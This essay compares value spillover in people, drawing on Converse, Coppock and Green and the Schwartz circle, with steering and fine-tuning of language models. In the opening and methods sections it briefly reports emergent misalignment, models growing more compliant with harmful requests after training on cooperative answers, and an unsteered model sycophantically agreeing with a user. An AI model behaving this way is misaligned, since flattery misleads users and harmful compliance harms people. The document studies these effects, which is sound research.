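# Does steering a model on one value shift its related values coherently, as in humans?

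## What does it mean for a change in one value to spread to related values?

When a person changes their mind about one thing, related opinions may change too. An article about a wasteful government railway might turn a reader against railway subsidies, and it might also reduce the reader's trust in public health care. The change in the reader's view of subsidies, which the article targeted, is the target effect. The loss of trust in health care is spillover, a change in an attitude, value or trait that the intervention did not target. Political scientists and psychologists have studied spillover in people since the 1960s. It can now be studied in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers can push a model toward a single trait or value and then measure the rest of its behaviour.

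The answer matters because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. If a model's values are linked in a known pattern, a little training on one good value would strengthen related ones too, and developers could predict the side effects. The same links would also spread harmful changes, as seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where a model behaves badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples. If the links differ from those in humans, training that looks harmless can have harmful effects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models on examples of cooperative answers, and all three became more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would predict.

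### Attitudes, values and dispositions

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as disliking rollercoasters or opposing a tax. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues distinguish attitudes from beliefs, which evidence can often settle (water freezes at 0°C). They also distinguish them from passing feelings, since a dieter may enjoy the smell of a bakery and still disapprove of cookies. They allow that an attitude can be a stored memory or a judgement formed on the spot. A shift on a survey scale therefore counts as attitude change even if it fades within the week, and readers of the experiments have to check separately how long it lasted.

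A value is a broad aim that a person uses as a guide across situations. Someone who values security may lock the door twice, keep savings in the bank and vote for more police. Attitudes range from strongly negative to strongly positive, but Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) point out in *Attitudes and Values* that values are mostly positive. Few people are against security or kindness, but people differ in which they put first, so a change in a value usually means a change in its priority.

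Values and attitudes are loosely connected. When Hanel and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India and the UK for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism. Two people's concern for equality could increase by the same amount and lead them to different conclusions about policy. Evidence that changing one value changes another therefore does not settle whether changing one policy opinion changes another, and evidence about policy opinions does not settle the question for values.

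A disposition, or trait, is a stable tendency in behaviour. Someone who reads every contract in full before signing, for example, has a cautious disposition. The word suits language models because it requires only an observable tendency, not aims or feelings behind it. Hunter and colleagues call this a "propensity", and their examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking. Researchers who write about a model's "values" also record behaviour of this kind, such as how often the model picks the answer that expresses a given value from two options.

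### Why a correlation is not enough

The usual terms come from the political scientist Philip Converse, whose *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) distinguished two ways opinions can be connected. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others at a single moment. For example, if an American opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, we can guess with fair success that the same person opposes nationalising industry, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the degree to which changing one opinion causes related opinions to change.

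Logic is the most obvious source of dynamic constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. But a logical link between ideas constrains a person's views only once they consider those ideas together. Converse noted that the Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the same ones who insisted on tax cuts.

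Converse argued that most opinions that go together do so for social reasons, which is why opinions can correlate strongly without any dynamic constraint between them. People in the same social position share interests and sources of information, so two of their opinions may correlate because both depend on that position. An argument that changes one opinion doesn't change the position, so it puts no pressure on the other opinion. People also get ideas in packages from parties and writers who present them as natural wholes, so they can learn which ideas go together without learning why. Converse expected most Americans of his day to know that communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain why. These packages also change over time. In 1964 the American temperance movement seemed to belong with the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years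 earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

Detecting dynamic constraint therefore takes an experiment. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green say the initial change must be real, large enough for its effects to show up elsewhere, and specific to one issue. Big historical events don't meet the last requirement. A terrorist attack, for example, bears directly on many policies, so two opinions can both change after it without either having changed the other. Randomly assigning people to receive an argument about issue A works better. If their opinion on A changes and their opinion on B does not, there is no dynamic constraint between the two, but if both change, the argument may have affected B directly. In one of Coppock and Green's experiments, opinions that correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 did not change when a related opinion did.

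Converse also saw that an inconsistency can be resolved in more than one way. Suppose a voter likes a party and shares its position on an issue, and the party then reverses that position. The voter can restore consistency either by changing position too or by liking the party less. The prediction that something else must change is therefore too weak to test. A useful theory has to specify in advance which values are related and in which direction each should change.

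### The Schwartz value circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz supplied such a theory. In *Basic Human Values*, he distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses and sorts them into four broad groups. The table below follows their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
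| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared: openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
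| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible because one action tends to serve both. Working for a promotion, for example, serves both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict. Time spent working for a promotion can't be spent helping a friend, which sets achievement against benevolence, and seeking novelty weakens time-honoured customs, which sets stimulation against tradition. Among the four broader groups of values, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) notes in *Understanding values* that people do pursue conflicting values, but through different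 acts at different times. Unlike the other values, tradition and conformity share a single wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite.

Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations, and Hanel and colleagues put the later count at over 80 countries. The arrangement of values replicates, although individuals differ widely in which values they rank highest.

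The circle also predicts how values relate to other measures. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, so that a plot of all ten looks like a wave. In Schwartz's example, more than 35,000 Europeans completed a values scale and rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with conformity and tradition. All of this evidence concerns static constraint in Converse's sense, since it comes from questionnaires that people fill in at a single moment. Using the circle to predict change requires the extra assumption that raising one value also raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites.

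A forecast with numbers needs a finer scale. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, divided the same circle into 19 values, and researchers who study values in written arguments added a twentieth, the pursuit of truth and objectivity. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, space the 20 evenly, which puts 360 ÷ 20 = 18 degrees between neighbours. They take the expected relation between two values to be the cosine of the angle between them:

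expected relation = cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps from one value to the other by the shorter way round. Starting from achievement, the formula gives:

| Steps (k) | Angle | Expected relation | A value at that distance from achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | Power through dominance over people |
| 3 | 54° | 0.59 | Face (keeping up a public image) |
| 5 | 90° | 0 | Security of society |
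| 7 | 126° | −0.59 | Conformity to rules |
| 10 | 180° | −1 | Benevolence as dependability |

Abootorabi and colleagues compare the expected and observed relations by correlation, which ignores units and measures how well the shapes of the two patterns match. A relation of 0.95 therefore does not mean that power should rise 95 percent as far as achievement does. The expected relation is a cosine, so it changes little near the target, from 1 for the target itself to 0.95 for its nearest neighbours, but by about 0.31 per step around the quarter turn. The 20 cosines also sum to zero. Of the 19 values other than the target, eight should rise, nine should fall and two should not move, so an intervention that raises every value does not fit the predicted pattern.

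The even spacing is a simplification. Abootorabi and colleagues call the circle an idealised model that human questionnaire data reproduce only approximately, so we should not expect a language model to match it perfectly. Schwartz's own claim is also weaker than the cosine formula, because he predicts only that relations decline steadily with distance. Results could therefore miss the formula's exact numbers and still follow the order he predicts.

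### Three ways to change a language model

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment. Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods of control by where they act. Of these places, the input, the activations and the weights matter most for values. The paper uses "steering" for all three. A narrower usage reserves the word for prompts and changes to activations, which keeps it distinct from retraining.

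A prompt changes the model's input. A developer can write an instruction that precedes every conversation ("put safety first in all your advice") or include a few sample answers for the model to imitate (Hunter and colleagues used eight). If the developer deletes this text, the model behaves as it did before.

To make a steering vector for a value, researchers most often collect questions with two answers each, one that expresses the value and one that does not. They run both answers through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average the difference over all the pairs. The resulting list of numbers marks a direction in the model's internal activity. While the model writes, they add this vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer. A negative strength pushes the model away from the value. The effect lasts only as long as they keep adding the vector.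 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which apply the same method to character traits.

Miehling and colleagues demonstrate the method on sycophancy. A user who introduces herself as a renowned researcher states her view and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. The unmodified model, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, cites her profile and agrees. With a sycophancy vector subtracted at layer 15, it replies that there is no global consensus. It also says it is just an AI assistant without personal opinions, which is a separate change from being less sycophantic. One answer is weak evidence, but it illustrates how steering one trait might also change another.

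Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects persist after training ends. It has two main forms. Training on example answers makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The set of examples can be small, and Hunter and colleagues used 50 per trait. In training by reward, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them for the trait, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Hunter and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times and used another language model as the grader. The two forms expose the model to different things. An example answer carries a tone, a length and a level of confidence along with the intended trait, and Hunter and colleagues concede that they cannot cleanly separate spillover caused by the model from spillover caused by these cues in the data.

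### Three tests of coherence

Changing one value can shift other values a lot without shifting them coherently, that is, in the way a theory of related values predicts. To count as coherent, a change should pass three tests.

The direction test is whether related values move the way the theory predicts. After a push toward achievement, power should rise and benevolence should fall. A study that measures only neighbouring values cannot apply this test properly, because those values would also rise if all values rose.

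The distance test is whether values closer to the steered value on the circle move more. Power should rise more than face, and societal security should barely change. If power, face and benevolence all rose by the same amount, two of the three would have moved in the predicted direction, but their positions on the circle would not explain the changes.

The baseline test is whether the pattern exceeds what any intervention would have caused. In experiments on people, researchers can largely check this with a control group that reads nothing or something unrelated. The problem is more severe with models, because retraining changes their behaviour whatever it is meant to teach. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned their models on answers designed to teach no particular trait, the models' traits still shifted. In Qwen3.5-9B, these shifts were about half the size of typical spillover from targeted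 training. Such drift appears whichever trait is targeted, so when a study trains only one trait, drift can look like a link between that trait and another.

One remedy is to steer toward many values in turn and compare the effects. Suppose that steering toward achievement raises a model's power-seeking answers by six points, but that steering toward the other values raises them by five points on average. Five of the six points then reflect how easily power shifts in general, and only one reflects its relation to achievement. Abootorabi and colleagues make this correction for every pair of values, and a matching one for values whose vectors have strong effects on everything. But the correction also removes any movement that all values share, so a model that had become better or worse across the board would appear unchanged. The raw changes therefore have to be read alongside the corrected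 ones.

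## When people change their mind on one issue, do their related opinions follow?

A short text can change what people think about one political issue, but their opinions on related issues mostly stay the same. Coppock and Green ran the central experiments, and later researchers have either built on their design or challenged it.

### What an experiment can rule out

Coppock and Green describe an experiment with four variables. The first is information about issue A, which the researchers give to some people at random. The second and third are a person's attitudes on issue A and issue B, as measured by a survey. The fourth is the person's belief system, meaning whatever ties the attitudes together. Researchers cannot observe this belief system, which could be a full ideology or something as narrow as a concern for small businesses.

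The information can change attitude B in several ways. It can change the belief system, which then changes both attitudes. It can change attitude A, which then changes B. Or it can change B without going through either the belief system or A. For example, an article about railway waste might remind a reader of a badly run hospital. Coppock and Green use the term "dynamic constraint" only for effects that pass through the belief system.

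They draw this as a diagram with an arrow for each possible influence. In their basic version attitudes cannot affect the belief system, B cannot affect A, and a belief system that affects one attitude must affect both. Five links remain that may be present or absent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 diagrams. In their *Supplementary Materials* (2020), they sort the 32 by the result each would produce:

| Attitudes that change | Diagrams that fit | Of these, diagrams with dynamic constraint |
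|---|---|---|
| A only | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 |

A change in A alone therefore rules out dynamic constraint, but a change in both attitudes cannot prove it, because nine of the 17 diagrams produce that result without dynamic constraint. Both conclusions still hold if a changed attitude can reshape the belief system afterwards, which raises the number of diagrams to 256.

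In practice, ruling out a link between opinions A and B requires a large enough effect on A, and routes to B that do not cancel, with one raising it while another lowers it. The result is also an average. Coppock and Green accept that different diagrams may hold for different people, so the result could miss a minority whose opinions are tightly linked.

### Four opinion articles

The main experiment used four libertarian opinion articles from the national press. They argued for funding transport through user fees instead of taxes, for a flat tax of 14.5 percent, for letting veterans buy private insurance, and for a kinder view of Wall Street. Each participant read one article or none, then answered four questions on each of the four issues. Coppock and Green suspected that if an article changed opinions on the other issues at all, it would do so by weakening confidence in government and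 strengthening faith in markets.

They ran the experiment on three samples. One came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and one from Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents. The third was an elite sample of Capitol Hill staff, journalists, political professionals and people who work in finance, 97 percent of whom read the news at least once a day. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ.

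| Sample | People | Average correlation between opinions on different issues | Effect on the article's own issue | Effect on the other issues | Spillover as a share of the target effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

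Of 48 estimated effects on an article's own issue, 39 were statistically significant. Of 144 effects on other issues, nine were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Coppock and Green resurveyed the elite sample after 10 days, and the Mechanical Turk sample after 10 and 30 days, to check whether related opinions changed later. The effects on the articles' own issues had shrunk but persisted, and opinions on the other issues had not changed.

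The average spillover across the three pooled samples is −1.7 percent of the target effect, with an interval from −8 to 6 percent. The published article gives 1.4 percent. *Errata*, a later note, corrects this and eight other misstatements without changing any conclusion. With either figure, an average spillover of even a tenth of the target effect would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Most of that precision comes from the two public samples, where opinions on different issues hardly correlated, so few respondents can have had a belief system that covered trains, taxes, veterans and banks. Coppock and Green reply that static and dynamic constraint need not go together, since two uncorrelated opinions could still rise by the same amount in everyone. That is true, but it gives little reason to expect that they would. A change had the best chance of spreading in the elite sample, and the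 interval there is wide enough to include a spillover of a quarter of the target effect. The experiment therefore rules out a large spillover among politically engaged people, but not a modest one.

The four articles also have less in common than their libertarian label suggests. The one on veterans argues mainly that Congress hides the future cost of veterans' care, which makes wars easier to start. The one on Wall Street is mostly about how finance helps companies make useful products, with only a sentence or two on regulation. A reader could fully accept either argument and see no reason to change their mind about the railways. Coppock and Green chose issues they thought were related. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt instead mapped the links between attitudes first, then used the map to predict which attitudes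 would change.

### Issues with closer links

In a second experiment, Coppock and Green used questions that all seem to depend on the same consideration. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". The extra words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a replication with almost 3,000 people.

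Everyone then answered two questions about prayer in public schools and two about same-sex marriage. The marriage questions were whether officials with religious objections may refuse to issue licences and whether the Constitution should ban such marriages. Answers to these four questions did not shift to match the first answer. The only significant shift was in the replication, and it was opposite to the expected direction. Support for letting officials refuse licences was 3.8 percentage points lower among people who had just read about religious employers.

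This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the extra words may have changed the question without changing anyone's opinion. Someone who thinks that only devout employers deserve an exemption would answer the two versions differently without changing their view. The same doubt applies to a companion experiment in the supplementary materials, which asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "aid to the poor". Support was 0.59 points lower for welfare, but the two groups' later answers about inequality and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, did not differ significantly. Both experiments show that a consideration raised by one question often has no effect on answers to the next, but they provide less evidence about what happens after a real change of mind.

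A third experiment did change what people believed. *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?* (Trump and White, 2018) tested whether learning about inequality makes people defend the economic system. Coppock and Green reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment. Participants saw a graph of income inequality in the United States, with a vertical axis that either ran from 0 to 100, so the rise looked small, or zoomed in on the data, so the rise looked dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased dramatically was 26 percentage points higher with the zoomed graph in the original study and 23 points higher in the replication. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither drop was statistically significant.

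Coppock and Green treat this as a case where dynamic constraint is most likely, since people who learn that inequality has soared should find the system less fair. But Trump and White tested the opposite prediction, that people justify a system more when they see how unequal it is, and they found no evidence for that either. If some readers became more critical and others more defensive, the average would hide both reactions. The original estimate is also imprecise. Only 336 people answered the fairness questions, and their data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of almost 0.4 standard deviations.

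Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) found some spillover between issues they had deliberately paired in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*. Of their 3,318 American participants, about a quarter read no argument, and the rest read short arguments from an unnamed senator. On both crime and terrorism, the senator called for stopping violence before it happens. On both health care and economic stimulus, the senator argued that the federal government cannot manage complicated problems. Participants then said how much they wanted the government to spend in each area. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, scored so that a positive effect is a move in the argument's direction.

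| Argument about | Effect on its own issue | Effect on the paired issue |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 3.99 | 0.36 (crime) |
| Crime | 1.68 | 2.97 (terrorism) |
| Health care | 2.22 | 2.71 (economic stimulus) |
| Economic stimulus | 5.5 | 0.81 (health care) |

The crime argument changed opinions on terrorism more than opinions on crime, and the health care argument changed opinions on stimulus spending about as much as opinions on health care. Neither effect worked in reverse. Hopkins and Mummolo explain this partly by how easily each opinion moves. Views on crime and health care barely shifted even after arguments about those issues, while views on stimulus spending may have moved a little after the crime argument too. Some of the apparent spillover therefore occurs because some opinions are easier to change, which is the problem the baseline test is meant to catch. Hopkins and Mummolo also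 note that the language of the health care argument could easily apply to the economy, which would make its effect on stimulus spending a direct one. Views on aid to the poor, the most distant issue, moved by no more than 1.2 points after any argument.

Coppock and Green review other experiments with similar results. In one, contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes about them but left opinions on immigration policy unchanged. In another, raising people's trust in government did not raise their support for redistribution.

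### When someone points out the connection

People can make their opinions consistent when they have a reason to. Coppock and Green showed this with an experiment inside the survey on religious employers. They asked whether respondents preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted more or less federal spending on education. About 30 percent contradicted themselves (24 percent in the replication), mostly by preferring a smaller government but more education spending. Coppock and Green then showed half of these people a message describing the contradiction and asked them about education again.

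Participants then gave their views on spending for Social Security, health care for elderly people and for poor people, defence and foreign aid. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), supporters of small government who had read the message scored 0.17 points lower than those who had not, and 0.15 points lower in the replication. Those who had not read it averaged 0.32 and 0.23, so the message removed more than half of the group's net support for extra spending. The contradiction was about schools, but the answers shifted on programmes that the message never mentioned. Some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but that would still mean they knew which answers were consistent.

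Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, tested whether a gentler hint would do. The idea behind the experiment is that people prefer consistent beliefs but find it costly to search their memory for inconsistencies. In Keskintürk's model, a person makes the effort only when

λ × (gap between the two beliefs)² > c × k

Here λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, and k is the effort the search takes. The factor c equals 1 when nothing draws attention to the link between the beliefs, and is lower when there is a cue. Suppose λ is 1, the gap is 0.3 and k is 0.2, so the left side is 0.09. Without a cue, the effort is 0.2, which is more than 0.09, so the person leaves the second belief alone. A cue that lowers c to 0.4 reduces the effort to 0.08, and the person brings the second belief into line with the first.

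Keskintürk preregistered the experiment's predictions before collecting data, then randomly divided 2,414 Americans into five groups. One group received information about income inequality, and another about social mobility, the chance of moving up or down the economic ladder. Two more groups received the same information followed by a sentence saying that, according to some experts, inequality and mobility may be connected. The fifth was a control group. The information strongly changed beliefs about its own topic but did not detectably change beliefs about the other, with or without the extra sentence. With the sentence, the estimated effects on the other topic were in the expected direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The resulting preprint, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, concludes that belief change may be largely confined to its own domain.

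Coppock and Green showed people a contradiction in their own answers, while Keskintürk told people only that two topics might be linked and left them to work out what that meant for their opinions. Most of Keskintürk's readers probably saw no conflict between their opinions, and so had no reason to change them. When Keskintürk showed respondents their answers on inequality and mobility side by side, a majority called them consistent.

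Results like these may be more common than the published record suggests. Keskintürk knows of at least a dozen people who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and says almost all of them leave such work unpublished. If so, the published exceptions are not a representative sample.

### Cases in which a second opinion moved

Coppock and Green single out one exception, a 2016 field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. Canvassers in Miami talked with voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights, and according to Coppock and Green the conversations also affected opinions on gay rights policy. The effect on attitudes towards transgender people was large. PBS reported that warmth towards them rose by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. By comparison, warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points in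 national surveys between 1998 and 2012.

It is harder to say how much the change spread to related views. Hopkins and Mummolo list the same experiment among those with limited evidence of spillover. Broockman stressed in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business that this was a single study and that a similar one about abortion had found no effect. The conversations could also have changed views on gay rights directly, even if views on transgender rights had not changed, because reasons for protecting one minority from discrimination apply just as well to another.

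Opinions about nuclear technology are a second possible exception. In a survey experiment with 1,003 people, described in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, Baron and Herzog found that persuasive information about either nuclear energy or nuclear weapons affected opinions about the other. Baron (2022) found the same in a further experiment, described in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*. Baron also argues that conceptual problems in Coppock and Green's formal model lead to "unnecessarily pessimistic conclusions" about what experiments can identify. Baron's own diagrams cover several interpretations of Converse's term "constraint".

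Suppose that information changes attitude A, and A then changes B without involving any wider belief system. This fits the wording of Converse's definition of dynamic constraint, but Coppock and Green do not count it in their model. If they did, 14 of the 17 diagrams in which both attitudes change would contain dynamic constraint, instead of eight. In the remaining three, B changes only because the information acts on it directly. A researcher who could rule out that direct effect could interpret movement in both attitudes as dynamic constraint in the broader sense.

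So Baron is right that positive results can show more than Coppock and Green allow, provided that the message doesn't bear directly on issue B. That condition is hardest to meet for closely related issues, which are also the ones where a change is most likely to spread. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons, for example, share a technology, a vocabulary and a set of fears, so a message that mentions radiation bears on both. Baron's objection doesn't affect the negative results. If an argument changes people's view of A but not of B, then on any reading the change in A did not change B, subject to the same limits of precision and averaging as before.

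### Where correlated opinions come from

Opinions on different issues correlated at 0.22 in the elite sample, and answers to the questions about religious employers, marriage and prayer correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 among the members of the public who answered them. If changing one opinion doesn't change the others, something else must have aligned them. Coppock and Green suggest that criticism did. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators scold politicians and activists every day for inconsistent positions. This amounts to the message about education spending, delivered more vehemently and repeated for years.

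Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup, in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, tested a broader version of this idea, that people adopt the positions their political group expects of them. To measure those expectations separately from people's own opinions, the researchers asked 961 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative about 16 issues. For each issue, participants said how other members of their group would react if they voted for a candidate with a given position. About half of them could earn a two-dollar bonus if their answer on a randomly chosen issue matched the most common answer in their group, which rewarded them for reporting the group's view instead of projecting their own.

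A single liberal-to-conservative dimension explained 52 percent of the variation in what people thought their group expected, but only 37 percent of the variation in what they themselves wanted. So many people know which positions go together but don't hold all of them. On average, 37 percent of liberals' departures from their group's position were made knowingly, as were 39 percent of conservatives'. People who identified most strongly with their group held the expected position 35 percentage points more often than those who identified least, mostly because they knowingly departed from it less often, not because they knew it better.

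That last comparison is a correlation, so Groenendyk and colleagues also ran an experiment. A random half of the participants answered the questions about their group before giving their own opinions, and the rest answered them afterwards. Thinking about the group first brought people's opinions closer to its expectations, even though the questions contained no arguments or new facts. The shift was 0.22 points for conservatives and 0.28 for liberals on a scale from 0 to 10, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. People who identified with neither side answered the same questions about one of the two groups, and the order made no significant difference to their opinions, as we would expect if the pressure comes from belonging to the group.

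In a follow-up with more specific policies on gay rights and immigration, the same change of order made both liberals and conservatives less likely to give an opinion at odds with their group's, though the effect for conservatives on gay rights was not statistically significant. These are short-lived effects within a single survey, so they cannot show how much of the correlation between opinions comes from conformity. Shared interests and shared sources of information, which Converse stressed, could also account for much of it. But the experiment does show that conformity can align many opinions at once without any of them affecting the others.

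It also explains why persuasion on one issue doesn't spread to related ones. An article against railway subsidies can convince a liberal reader about railways, but it does not change what other liberals expect that reader to think about taxes or banks. By the same reasoning, several opinions should shift together if the group's expectations change or if the person identifies with a different group. The articles, graphs and arguments in these experiments were not designed to change either of those, or to change a broad value such as equality, as the psychologist Gregory Maio and colleagues tried to do.

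## When one of a person's values is strengthened, do the others shift with it?

The most direct experimental test suggests that they do. British students who learned that their peers prized values such as equality and loyalty gave more weight to other values of the same kind and less to values on the opposite side of the Schwartz circle, such as wealth and authority. This pattern is much clearer than any in the research on policy opinions. But the students ranked their values, so moving some up necessarily moved others down.

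### Invented feedback about fellow students

In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues recruited 175 students at Cardiff University and dropped nine who became suspicious. Each student first ranked 16 values, four from each of the circle's broad groups. The four self-transcendence values, for example, were loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace.

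The researchers then randomly assigned the students to five conditions. In four of them, students saw what they believed was the average ranking by students at their university. The researchers had made it up, putting one broad group of values in the top four places. The students wrote down those four values and their own top four, then compared the lists. They read a paragraph about the kind of people who hold the favoured values, then explained in their own words why Cardiff students cared about them. Psychologists call this method value self-confrontation. It is meant to work by making people notice a gap between their values and their picture of themselves, which leaves them dissatisfied, so they change their priorities to close it. The control group memorised terms from a passage about memory.

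Everyone then ranked 16 new values, again four from each group. A student who had read that others prize equality and loyalty now had to rank values such as honesty, forgiveness, social justice and broad-mindedness. Nobody could copy the invented ranking, because it contained none of the new values.

The table gives the average change in rank for each group of values. A positive number means that the group moved up.

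| Values that the feedback promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Self-transcendence | 2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | 2.33 | 0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | 2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | 0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | 2.74 |

In all four experimental conditions, the promoted value group rose by more than two ranks and the opposite group fell by roughly two. The ranks of the two value groups in between did not differ reliably from those in the control group. This result passes the direction test and, as far as four broad groups allow, the distance test. The control group provides the baseline. However, the students never ranked the original 16 values again, so we don't know how far the values named in the feedback moved and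 can't express the spillover as a share of the target effect.

### What a ranking can show

In a ranking, some values can rise only if others fall, so a student who came to care more about honesty could rank wealth lower while caring about it as much as before. When four self-transcendence values rise by 2.34 places each, they gain 4 × 2.34 = 9.36 places in total, and the other 12 values must lose about as many. If the loss were spread evenly, each would fall by 0.78 places.

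A ranking guarantees that some values fall, but it does not determine which ones. Self-enhancement values fell by 2.60 places, while openness values fell by 0.13 and conservation values rose by 0.38. If the ranking were the whole explanation, we would expect all three groups to fall. Maio and colleagues make the same argument, noting that the significant losses were always in the opposing group. The invented rankings did not show this pattern, since they put opposing and unrelated values at about the same average rank, between 10 and 11.

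We still can't tell from the ranks whether the students came to care less about wealth and authority. They may have cared as much as before and put these values last because something had to come last. The experiment shows which values people give up first when they have to give one up, but not that people who start to care more about others lose interest in success.

In Coppock and Green's terms, the paragraph about the favoured values could also have affected the second set of values directly, without first changing the ones it named. Students in the self-transcendence condition read that their peers were concerned for the welfare of all human beings. That describes the whole group of values, including social justice and forgiveness, which came up only in the second ranking. It may also have made authority and wealth look like the wrong answer. The feedback was also about what fellow students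 value, and Groenendyk and colleagues found that thinking about what one's group expects can shift several opinions at once.

The sample was small, with about 33 students per condition, and four in five were women. The students gave their second ranking in the same session as the feedback. Earlier studies with this method found that changes in the targeted values persisted over six months, but Maio and colleagues did not test how long changes in unmentioned values last. They also call the procedure heavy-handed.

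### Behaviour after a reminder of a value

Maio and colleagues ran four more experiments to see whether merely bringing a value to mind, a technique called priming, changes what people do. Students unscrambled sentences or memorised lists containing words for one value, such as "successful" and "capable" for achievement. Control groups saw neutral words, such as the names of furniture or food. Everyone then did a task that seemed unrelated to the words.

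In the experiment on modesty, 116 students compared themselves with the average student on 20 good and 20 bad traits. To measure cleanliness, the researchers gave 58 students a leaky pen and sticky crayons and recorded how soon they reached for the wipes or asked for a new pen. To measure curiosity, they asked 60 students which quiz answers they wanted to know more about. Only the last experiment, with 112 students, measured behaviour on both sides of a conflict. The researchers recorded how many words the students found in a puzzle and how much time they offered to give to unpaid research.

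| Behaviour (and the value it expresses) | After words for that value | After neutral words | After words for the opposing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying one's own bad traits; lower is more modest (tradition) | 109.56 | 116.62 | 121.39 |
| Cleaning up early, on a scale from 1 to 4 (security) | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.30 |
| Share of unknown answers the student wanted to learn about (self-direction) | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
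| Words found, in standard deviations (achievement) | 0.71 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Time volunteered, in standard deviations (benevolence) | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.73 |

All five rows are in the predicted order. The last column shows whether one value suppresses behaviour that serves its opposite. Only two of the five effects in that column were statistically significant at the usual level, compared with neutral words. Stimulation words made students less modest, and achievement words made them volunteer less. The effect on modesty was significant only when students rated themselves on bad traits, not good ones.

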